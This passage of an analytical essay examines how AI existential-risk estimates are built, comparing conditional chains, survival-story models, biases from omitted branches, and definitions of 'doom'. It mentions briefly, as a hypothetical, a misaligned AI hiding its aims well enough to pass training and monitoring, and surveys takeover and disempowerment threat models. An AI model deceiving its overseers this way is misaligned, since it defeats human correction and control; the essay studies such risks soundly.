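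He says that each probability is conditional on the other barriers failing. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he could imagine the first four barriers failing and still be unsure that the fifth would fail. He also noted that even with a 90% chance of failure at each barrier, the chance that all five fail is only 59%. One commenter objected that mistakes in those 90% judgements would be correlated. If 90% is the correct conditional probability at every step, 59% is exact. The objection applies to someone who estimates each 90% separately, without considering what the earlier failures would reveal.

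Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that a person can say he is conditioning his estimates without doing so. His best evidence is the pair of barriers that concern alignment. The blogger argues that more sophisticated methods would work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. But an estimate at this point in the chain must assume that ordinary training of that sort has already failed. Harms also asks why the two barriers are separate. A 70% chance of success at each implies a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or another, and a reader who accepted 70% twice may well hesitate over 91%.

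Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by a rough sense of what is usual without looking at its details. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year, because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Over a century, this gives a 63% chance of extinction. The loose method produces a high risk in this example because survival is now the outcome that requires every step.

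Later in his reply, Harms uses a chain of steps himself. He says the shutdown barrier requires the AI to be frightening, people to notice, nations to band together, the effort to succeed and the ban to last. He quotes the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, and calls 60% insanely overconfident. He may be partly teasing, but these five steps surely depend on each other too, since an accident bad enough to unite governments would also make a lasting ban more likely. One in three is therefore probably too low, for the same reason that Harms thinks 2.6% is too low.

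The dispute over conditioning matters because dependence between the branches could double or triple the total. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that other methods work from 70% to 40%, the total rises from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also falls from 60% to 40%, the total is 7.8%. The engineers' question about shared causes leads to a similar figure. An AI system that hides its aims very well might get past ordinary training, more sophisticated methods and monitoring for near-misses. The blogger's numbers imply a 3.6% chance that all three barriers fail if superintelligent agents exist. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such agents would be this good at deception has to put that joint failure at 10% or more, which makes the total at least 7.2% if the other two numbers stay the same.

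Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine. The blogger's numbers then require him to be 97% sure that things turn out fine if somebody builds it, and he can examine that claim directly. Using fewer stages reduces the chances of getting a conditional probability wrong, but it also leaves out his reasons for being so sure. Better conditioning seems able to double or triple his estimate of the risk. It can't by itself raise that estimate to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, who differ from him mainly about whether any current training method could make a superintelligent system safe.

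## Routes that a tree leaves out

A model is conjunctive if the outcome requires all of several conditions, as catastrophe in Carlsmith's tree requires all six premises. It is disjunctive if any one condition is enough. Most real disasters combine the two. A candle, a faulty wire or lightning can each burn down a house, but only under further conditions, such as curtains near the candle and nobody in the room. A chain of conditional probabilities covers one such route, so even perfect estimates for every step of Carlsmith's chain would give only the probability of catastrophe by that route, not the total probability.

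Call the route R and the catastrophe D. If completing the route guarantees the catastrophe, then:

P(D) = P(R) + P(not R) × P(D | not R)

P(R) is 5.1% on Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. Anyone who quotes that figure as the total risk from AI assumes that AI causes no catastrophe in the other 94.9% of futures. If the chance of catastrophe in those futures is 5%, the total is 9.8%. If it is 10%, the total is 14.6%. A fairly unlikely route can therefore add a lot to the total, because its probability applies to the 94.9% of futures in which the main route does not lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that bypasses one of his premises, and he never meant his 5% to cover every way that AI could end in catastrophe.

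### Catastrophe as the default

In Carlsmith's tree, catastrophe requires a particular series of events, and survival is the outcome if any of them doesn't happen. Soares's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* reverses this, naming three things that must all go right to avoid ruin. The state of the world has to allow somebody to use advanced AI to good effect, researchers have to solve alignment well enough for that purpose, and the organisations that build the AI have to use it well.

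Suppose a person has no strong view about any of the questions and answers 50% to each. If catastrophe requires four things, she gives it a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If survival requires four things, survival gets the 6.25% and catastrophe gets 93.75%. The results differ because nobody considers every possible future, and the first method counts the unexamined ones as survival while the second counts them as catastrophe. A consistent reasoner who considered every future would get the same probability of catastrophe either way, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

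Soares and Carlsmith can both be right about the form of the problem. Humanity's survival is conjunctive across routes to catastrophe, because every route must fail, but disjunctive within a route, because any one failed step is enough to block it. One route with four steps at 50% each gives a risk of 6.25%. Ten independent routes of that kind give a risk of 48%, though a shared cause that blocks or opens several routes together would lower that figure. Much of the dispute over the default is therefore about how many separate routes there are and whether whatever blocks one also blocks the others.

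One way to avoid missing a route is to divide the possibilities by questions that must have an answer. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the deaths were intended. Intended deaths fall into four classes, according to whether a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intended them, and unintended deaths form a fifth. They note that human survival requires preventing all five, which they call a tautology. *TASRA* (2023) sorts harms to society from AI into six types and calls the result an exhaustive decision tree, although the tree only classifies harms and has no probabilities. One type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators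 intended and whether it serves those intentions.

These divisions give every harm a category, but people may still not have thought of the most likely harms in each one. Someone estimating the risk of unintended deaths will probably base her answer on the two or three ways she can picture them happening, whatever else the category includes.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two ways for each premise to fail, and call these survival stories:

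- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. AI systems holding political power would not count if they left people a good deal of personal freedom. Their estimates cover a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's ended in 2070, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

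They treat the stories as layers of protection in a "Swiss cheese" model, which safety researchers use to picture an accident as something that gets through a hole in every slice. If T, C, A and O stand for the four stories in the order above, the probability of destruction is:

P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | neither T nor C) × P(not O | none of T, C or A)

This is the chain rule again. In a note to their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues observe that negating each premise of an argument for catastrophe gives a survival story. Carlsmith's six premises would give six stories, and Bentham's Bulldog's five barriers are already survival stories. The difference is that futures nobody listed count as survival in Carlsmith's tree but as destruction when survival stories are used.

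Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for each story. A technical plateau has to last for millennia, but obstacles such as a shortage of training data may matter only for decades. Preventing superintelligence may also not be enough, because millions of AI systems with only human-level ability might be dangerous if they controlled weapons and much of the economy.

A ban requires wide agreement that AI is dangerous, and competitors have to stop racing each other for the rewards. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways to bring this about. They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, but admit that no such accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

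Alignment in their sense is a weak requirement, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics would meet it. But AI systems will need scarce resources and may resist human control. If a harmless system flew off into space, companies would go back to developing one they could exploit.

Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over long periods. A 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction each year adds up to a 26% chance over 3,000 years. AI may help improve safety, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger to outpace safety improvements from time to time as new abilities appear.

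They then calculate the risk for five imaginary people. Each percentage in the table below is the chance that a layer works if all the layers above it have failed.

| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
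| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

Two of the figures in their discussion are wrong. They say the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two estimates of the chance of destruction. The estimates for survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, a ratio of about three. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and put the resulting risk of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

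Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that denying this requires unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least 75% to keep the risk under 5%. The multiplication supports their conclusion less well than they suggest, because someone who gives each of the four layers only 53% already gets a risk just under 5%, and 53% is not unreasonable confidence. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the particular difficulties they raise push most of the layers to 50% or below.

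They say that the stories face "structurally independent" challenges. The chain rule doesn't require independence, but a reader who judges each layer separately does. They also admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible bottlenecks make alignment harder to guarantee, and an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to oversee. The reader should therefore be less confident in oversight once she supposes that alignment has failed.

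Work on one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They therefore want some safety work to aim at turning accidents into bans, which they call accident leveraging. The example is extreme, but it shows why we can't model a policy by raising just one probability in the table.

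### Replies and answers

*Philosophy of AI* published several commentaries on the article, and Cappelen and colleagues answered them in December 2025.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who had earlier published an argument like Carlsmith's, objects that the four stories may not be exhaustive. His example is a multipolar future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. No plateau has occurred, the systems are not aligned, and humans may no longer be able to detect or disable them. Humanity might still survive because no single system is strong enough to take over and the others would resist an attempt. Dung compares this to the present, when no individual human can destroy humanity and people who want to do so find it hard to cooperate in large groups.

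In the original article, Cappelen and colleagues classed a multipolar future under oversight, along with rescue by God, aliens or the operators of a simulation. They classed the merging of humans with AI under alignment. Dung replies that if people don't picture a multipolar future when they choose a probability for oversight, they leave it out of their estimate, even if the definition includes it. He also thinks it doesn't help to add a fifth story called "anything else", since people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of.

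In another commentary, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred add a neglected possibility to one of the listed stories. They suggest that mass unemployment caused by rapid automation might create the political will for a ban, whereas the original article had considered reflection, persuasion by AI systems, and accidents. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they know of no good case in which fear of unemployment permanently stopped automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol because of a law with that sort of origin. Unrest in one country would also do little to stop AI development in another. These seem good reasons to give the possibility a low probability, but nobody had considered how likely it was until someone raised it.

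In their reply to Dung, they accept multipolar futures as a fifth story and connect it with research on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems that people trust help to control stronger ones. They also offer a simple model in which each superintelligent system has an illustrative 40% chance of being aligned. If there is one system, humanity has a 40% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 40% of them are aligned and control about 40% of the resources, so humanity survives with that share. A cautious person would prefer the second case. But the systems may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to kill humans whatever the others do, and aligned systems may be weaker because alignment reduces their abilities. The reply leaves open which case is better.

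Dung concludes more generally that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because adding an omitted story would lower the estimate. A single argument for catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound, since other routes to catastrophe would add to the risk. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

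| Type of model | Catastrophe happens if | Risk with four items at 50% each | Likely effect of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's premises | every premise is true | 6.25% | Another route to catastrophe is missing, so the risk looks too low |
| Survival stories | every story fails | 6.25% | Another way to survive is missing, so the risk looks too high |
| Soares's conditions | any condition fails | 93.75% | Another condition for survival is missing, so the risk looks too low |

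Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list isn't complete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it.

Adding a fifth story that has probability r of saving humanity after the other four have failed multiplies the risk by 1 − r. If r is 10%, the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5.6%, and if r is 50%, it becomes 3.1%. The party comparison is meant to show that r is small. But it relies on people's long experience of friends missing parties, and there is no comparable experience of civilisations surviving superintelligent AI.

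Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects from the other direction that harm from AI may accumulate instead of arriving in one decisive event. Before a financial crisis, banks can run down their reserves for years without visible damage, until a shock makes many of them fail together. Similarly, widespread use of moderately capable AI in politics, business and the military could make society fragile even if no single system became extremely powerful. A technical plateau would not prevent this. An accident would not necessarily lead to a ban either, because society might absorb each shock until it was too weak to absorb another.

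If Vredenburgh is right, a listed survival story could come true and humanity could still be destroyed, so the survival-story figure would no longer be an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their long time frame already covers such cases. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to cause extinction, so by their definition there was no technical plateau. This keeps the formula valid but makes a technical plateau less likely, so a reader who gave it 50% while thinking only of superintelligence should lower that number. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that an AI race could lead to nuclear war before anyone builds powerful AI, and say that they did not set out to list every way humanity might fail to survive. The total risk from AI, including such a war, could therefore exceed their upper bound.

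In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc questions whether destruction should be the default. Nation states pursue long-term goals and come into conflict with many people, but that alone doesn't make them likely to destroy humanity. He would want to see a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. He accepts that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this doesn't mean an AI would seek it to the point of destroying humanity. A father, for example, needs some power to look after his children but doesn't always benefit from more.

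Cappelen and colleagues reply that they gave reasons to think alignment less likely and never claimed to prove that it fails. They add that states deter one another because they are comparably strong, which may not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. Even states, they say, might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe within thousands of years. Both replies are reasonable, but they are arguments for particular probabilities. Choosing one view as the default gives no such argument, and Dung is right that neither side may assume its own view until the other disproves it.

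### Grossi's extra branches

Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tries to show that the moderate optimist's 6.25% is too low even for someone who has no reason to favour one answer over another. He points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI will probably involve other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. So he divides oversight into a kind that relies on aligned AI and a kind that does not, and gives each half of the original 50%. Once alignment has failed, the first kind is impossible. He concludes that oversight has only a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

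0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

The rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase, though Grossi calls it roughly 33%. He next treats a ban on AI research as a crude third kind of oversight, which is also impossible by this stage because the cultural plateau has failed. The 50% chance that oversight works is now split equally among the three kinds. Two of them are impossible, so oversight has a one in six chance of working, and the total risk becomes 10.4%.

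The increase comes from subtracting the same possibility twice. Grossi accepts the original definition, by which oversight counts only if alignment has failed. If both plateaus have failed, alignment has a 50% chance, and Grossi gives oversight without aligned AI a 25% chance. By the definition, all of that 25% lies in the half of futures where alignment fails, so the probability of oversight within that half is 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 50%, and the total risk returns to 6.25%. His 9.375% would be correct if oversight without aligned AI were just as likely to work when alignment succeeds as when it fails, but the definition rules that out.

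His method's answer also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If somebody listed ten equally likely kinds of oversight, nine of which relied on an earlier layer, the risk would rise to 11.9%, though nothing about the world would have changed. Grossi notes that it is controversial to assign equal probabilities to alternatives when one has no reason to think any of them more likely.

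Grossi's point about AI overseeing AI doesn't need that rule. In their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity to a castaway who can be rescued by either of two boat companies. The relevant probability for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't. Grossi adds that the second company might learn about the castaway from the first company's crew, in which case it is less likely to send a boat if the first company hasn't. Someone who believes that oversight would depend heavily on aligned AI, and who therefore gives it a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed, should indeed arrive at 9.375%, without any counting of categories.

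Grossi's second argument concerns the catch-all story, "humanity survives in some other way". With no information about it, he gives it a 50% chance of working if the other four fail, which halves the risk to 3.125%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four equally possible stories, he gives each of them 50% too, and the risk falls to 0.39%. These very different answers seem equally justified, so he thinks that probably nobody can give a number or even a range for the total risk. The laser is an example that supports his view that unknown possibilities are hard to foresee. Bell Laboratories at first refused to apply for a patent on it because it saw no use for it in the telephone business.

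The two answers are not equally justified, however. A person who gives the whole catch-all a 50% chance can't also give 50% to each of its four separate parts, because the whole would then have a 94% chance. To be consistent, she must give each part about a 16% chance, conditional on the earlier parts failing, which leaves the risk at 3.125%. Finding four promising new ways to survive might be a good reason to raise the 50%, because that would be new information.

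The catch-all's probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the moderate optimist's risk lies between 0 and 6.25%. Grossi worries that unknown stories might interact with the known ones. The chain rule allows for this if the catch-all comes last, because its probability is then conditional on the other four having failed. His argument therefore does not change Dung's upper bound, but it is a good reason not to treat that bound as a best estimate.

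### How people judge what is missing

Cappelen and colleagues trust that they would notice if their list had a large gap. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested that kind of confidence in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is an engineer's diagram that begins with a failure, in this case a car that won't start, and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

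Other participants saw a pruned tree, without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. These causes now belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree had given the three branches and "all other problems" a combined 47%, so "all other problems" should have received about that much in the pruned tree, but it received 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that people could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

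Experience with cars did not remove the effect. Professional mechanics who saw a pruned tree gave 22% to its "other" branch, while mechanics who saw the full tree gave 44% to the same causes. The first group already knew about the omitted causes, such as faults in the ignition system.

The experimenters had deliberately removed some of the most common causes, so their results don't show that every list has a large gap. Participants who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" only about 8%, and the remainder for a good list of survival stories might be equally small. Some participants may also have put a missing cause under a related heading, such as a faulty starter under the battery, much as Cappelen and colleagues put multipolar futures under oversight. But the experiment does show that feeling a list is complete is weak evidence that it is. Even mechanics failed to notice large gaps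 in a subject they knew well, which makes the party comparison less reassuring.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggest that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true and its rival B is not is:

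P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

People usually judge an event more probable when it is described as a list of specific possibilities than when it is described in general terms, because the list reminds them of possibilities they would have overlooked and makes those possibilities easier to imagine. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated the probability that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and their average was 58%. Other students estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

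Suppose a reader gives "catastrophe" a support of 1 and "survival" a support of 4, which puts the risk at 20%. If a list of detailed routes to catastrophe doubles the support for catastrophe, her estimate rises to 33%. If a list of ways to survive instead raises the support for survival to 6, her estimate falls to 14%. In either case, she may have learned nothing about AI except which possibilities to keep in mind. Critch and Tsimerman describe routes to extinction partly because people in policy debates keep asking "But how?". Their stories answer that question, but probably also make extinction seem more likely than an equally good list of ways to survive would.

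The same bias affects small allowances for the unknown. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for routes outside his premises, and Cappelen and colleagues believe that few ways to survive are missing from their list. Both are judgements about an "other" branch, and both probably allow too little for it. That would make Carlsmith's estimate of the risk too low and theirs too high. We can't infer the size of these errors from the car experiment, because causes of breakdowns and futures with AI have little in common.

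Dung's proposal to use both methods gives a person some protection, because she has to list both the routes to catastrophe and the ways of surviving. She would have to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same period for both lists, which Carlsmith's figures and the survival stories do not share. If her separate routes to catastrophe came to 10% and her separate ways of surviving to 60%, the remaining 30% would belong to futures she had not described. If she had used only one method, she would have assigned all of that 30% to one side without noticing.

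## Dividing the future into a few end states

When a modeller groups futures into one end state, they all count as the same outcome. Carlsmith's tree has two end states, existential catastrophe and everything else. Most people who quote a P(doom) use the same two, calling them "doom" and "no doom".

A good set of end states is mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that every future belongs to exactly one state. Overlaps and gaps stop the probabilities from adding up to 1. The futures within each state are also similar in value, because a decision tree gives the whole state a single value. A state that mixes good futures with bad ones can make the expected values wrong.

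"Doom" and "no doom" are exclusive and exhaustive once doom is defined exactly, because "no doom" covers every other outcome. The pair therefore avoids the gaps found in lists of survival stories. But the futures within each state differ enormously in value. If doom means extinction, "no doom" includes the end of poverty and disease, another century much like the last one, and a war that kills a billion people.

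### Futures that are hard to place

Suppose AI systems run the world and treat people well. Everyone has a home, medicine and free time, but humans can never take back control. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list on LessWrong, includes several such futures. In "Zoo-keeper AI", a misaligned system keeps some humans alive and fairly undisturbed while it pursues its own aims. In "Descendant AI", humanlike machines gradually replace the original humans, and most people feel good about it. The list counts both as futures in which we survive, although "Descendant AI" seems to end with no biological humans.

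Cappelen and colleagues don't count AI rule as destruction if people keep enough personal freedom, but Carlsmith was nearly certain that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

*Levels of Doom*, a short essay, proposes three levels: extinction, disempowerment, and "eutopia", a good future in which people also keep real influence. To count as eutopia, a future must give biological humans the resources and freedom to become more than human themselves, with no fixed limit on how much they can matter in the long run. The essay notes that some people take "disempowerment" to imply extinction, while others, who already feel powerless and content, think it sounds fine, so the two groups argue past each other. Showing that AIs might care just enough about humans to keep them alive answers Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction, but much of his reasoning would still lead to disempowerment.

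Harm can also be enormous but temporary. An AI-designed virus that killed 15% of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if civilisation fully recovered. It would still meet the threshold in a question from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. According to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article, the institute asks about AI catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population.

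*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and judged that 18 had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, so this class also mixes very different amounts of harm.

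The hardest case to classify is one in which courts, elections and newspapers slowly stop working, although no AI takes power and no disaster happens. Politicians rely on systems that few people understand, and voters no longer know what to believe. This decay might be reversible for decades and then become permanent without anyone noticing. A tree with only two end states counts this world as "no doom" until the decay passes some threshold, which nobody has defined.

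### How P(doom) changes with the definition

Suppose a forecaster has these beliefs about the coming century:

| Future | Probability | P(doom) if doom includes this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Humans survive without power, in misery | 10% | 15% |
| Humans survive without power, in comfort | 20% | 35% |
| No AI takeover, but institutions decay for good | 10% | 45% |
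| A disaster kills hundreds of millions, then society recovers | 15% | 60% |
| None of these | 40% | |

She can honestly give a P(doom) of 5%, 35% or 60% with the same beliefs about the future, depending on which end states she counts as doom. Counting just one more, the future in which people live comfortably but have no power, raises her figure from 15% to 35%.

Published figures mix definitions in the same way. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),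 an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

The combined question doesn't show how much of a respondent's answer is for extinction. A researcher who says 10% may think extinction is nearly that likely or almost impossible. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction alone above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is consistent, his answer to AI Impacts' broader question, which has no time limit, must also be above 10% and could be far higher.

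Even estimates of extinction alone can be hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's estimate with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

The definition attached to an estimate often changes when others repeat the number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yet it reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose question covered both extinction and disempowerment. It also lists 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% as his estimate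 of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. The 46% comes from a 2023 post by Christiano and is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance that most humans die in those ten years at 20%.

### When the policy with the lower P(doom) is worse

Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and doom has a value of 0. Under policy A, doom has a probability of 10%, and the future is worth 90 on average if humanity avoids it. Under policy B, doom has a probability of 8%, but the future is worth only 60 if humanity avoids it. B might, for example, hand all advanced AI to one permanent authority, which prevents some accidents but governs badly. The expected values are:

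A: 0.90 × 90 = 81

B: 0.92 × 60 = 55.2

Anyone who looks only at P(doom) chooses B, although A is much better. The two-state tree has no place to record that B makes survival worse. One more end state is enough to correct the ranking. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 and a poor one 20:

| End state | Value | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 78.75% | 46% |
| Poor future | 20 | 11.25% | 46% |
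| Doom | 0 | 10% | 8% |
| Expected value | | 81 | 55.2 |

A two-state tree still ranks policies correctly if survival is equally valuable under all of them, and it can do so even if the values differ somewhat. B remains the better policy as long as its surviving futures are worth more than 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%, of A's, so a reduction in risk of two percentage points justifies only a small loss of quality. If A had a 50% risk of doom and B a 10% risk, B would be better as long as its surviving futures were worth more than about 56% of A's. People who think doom very likely can therefore rely more safely on P(doom) alone, at least when they compare policies that would reduce it a lot.

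### Finer classifications

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe five futures. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls. In "Futurama", AI has an effect like that of the industrial revolution and is mostly good for people. In "AI-Dystopia", similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality. The other two futures have superintelligent systems that no longer need humans, but look after us in "Singularia" and cause our extinction in "Paperclipalypse".

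These worlds mainly help to answer what regulation should do. Aaronson and Barak think regulation matters little if AI fizzles. In Futurama, they think it should keep power from concentrating, so that the world doesn't slide into AI-Dystopia. In Paperclipalypse, anything short of a worldwide ban enforced by armies might be futile. One reader added that the five worlds help explain why two groups of AI critics talk past each other, since one is choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia and the other between Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

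Aaronson and Barak's worlds would make poor end states for a probability tree. They chose extreme cases, gave no probabilities, and expect that the real future may mix the worlds or move from one to another. They also say that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a success. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson answered that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one regards life as a cyborg.

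*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on LessWrong, comes closer to a set of end states for a tree. Its author wanted to replace the two-way split between living happily ever after and everyone dying. Eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone creates superintelligence and whether AI takes control of the planet's resources, lead to twelve outcomes. The author ranks these by personal preference, from a eutopia that also respects animals and AI systems down to an AI that deliberately maximises human suffering. Comfortable life under AI rule ranks seventh, above AI tyranny and human extinction.

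Yes-or-no questions produce exclusive and exhaustive classes if each answer is clear, and the post sets measurable thresholds for several of its questions. "Kill everyone" means a population decline of more than 99.9% within a century of an AI takeover, which could leave about eight million people alive. But the author concedes that many worlds will be hard to classify and that the classes overlap in value. The classes also stop being exclusive if life differs greatly from place to place, because the author treats this as several endgames happening together. A commenter objected that "major catastrophe", ninth in the ranking, is an event rather than a lasting condition, since humanity could recover and reach another outcome. The author replied that most of the classes are meant to describe the next few centuries or so, not eternity.

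AI Impacts uses five classes defined by value. Its survey asks researchers to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The answers show how many people take both extremes seriously, which a single P(doom) would not show. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

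This scale is exhaustive, and each class has a fairly uniform value by definition. But respondents have to decide how bad a comfortable life without power would be, so their answers combine predictions with ethics. Nobody could settle afterwards which class had come true. Someone could check a class such as "population decline of more than 99.9%", but it includes futures of different value. Any classification of AI outcomes probably involves some trade-off between using classes that can be checked and grouping futures of similar value.

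A classification can also leave out the harms that people worry about most. Portfolio reports that in the survey published in 2026, 83% of researchers thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that a choice between apocalypse and redemption means ignoring data centres and AI weapons. A two-state tree puts such harms under "no doom", which is reasonable for someone studying extinction, but it means that a forecast of "no doom" isn't a forecast that things will go well.

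### Survival and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the quality of surviving futures his main subject. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. If a lost future is worth roughly nothing, then:

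expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

In an illustration close to his own view, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating all risk to survival.

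He concludes only that work on flourishing is comparable in importance to work on survival, not 36 times as important, because nobody knows how to make the distant future much better. He calls this the strongest argument against his view. But he adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or fragile, so its future is likely to be worse than average. A modeller who uses one fixed value for survival will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

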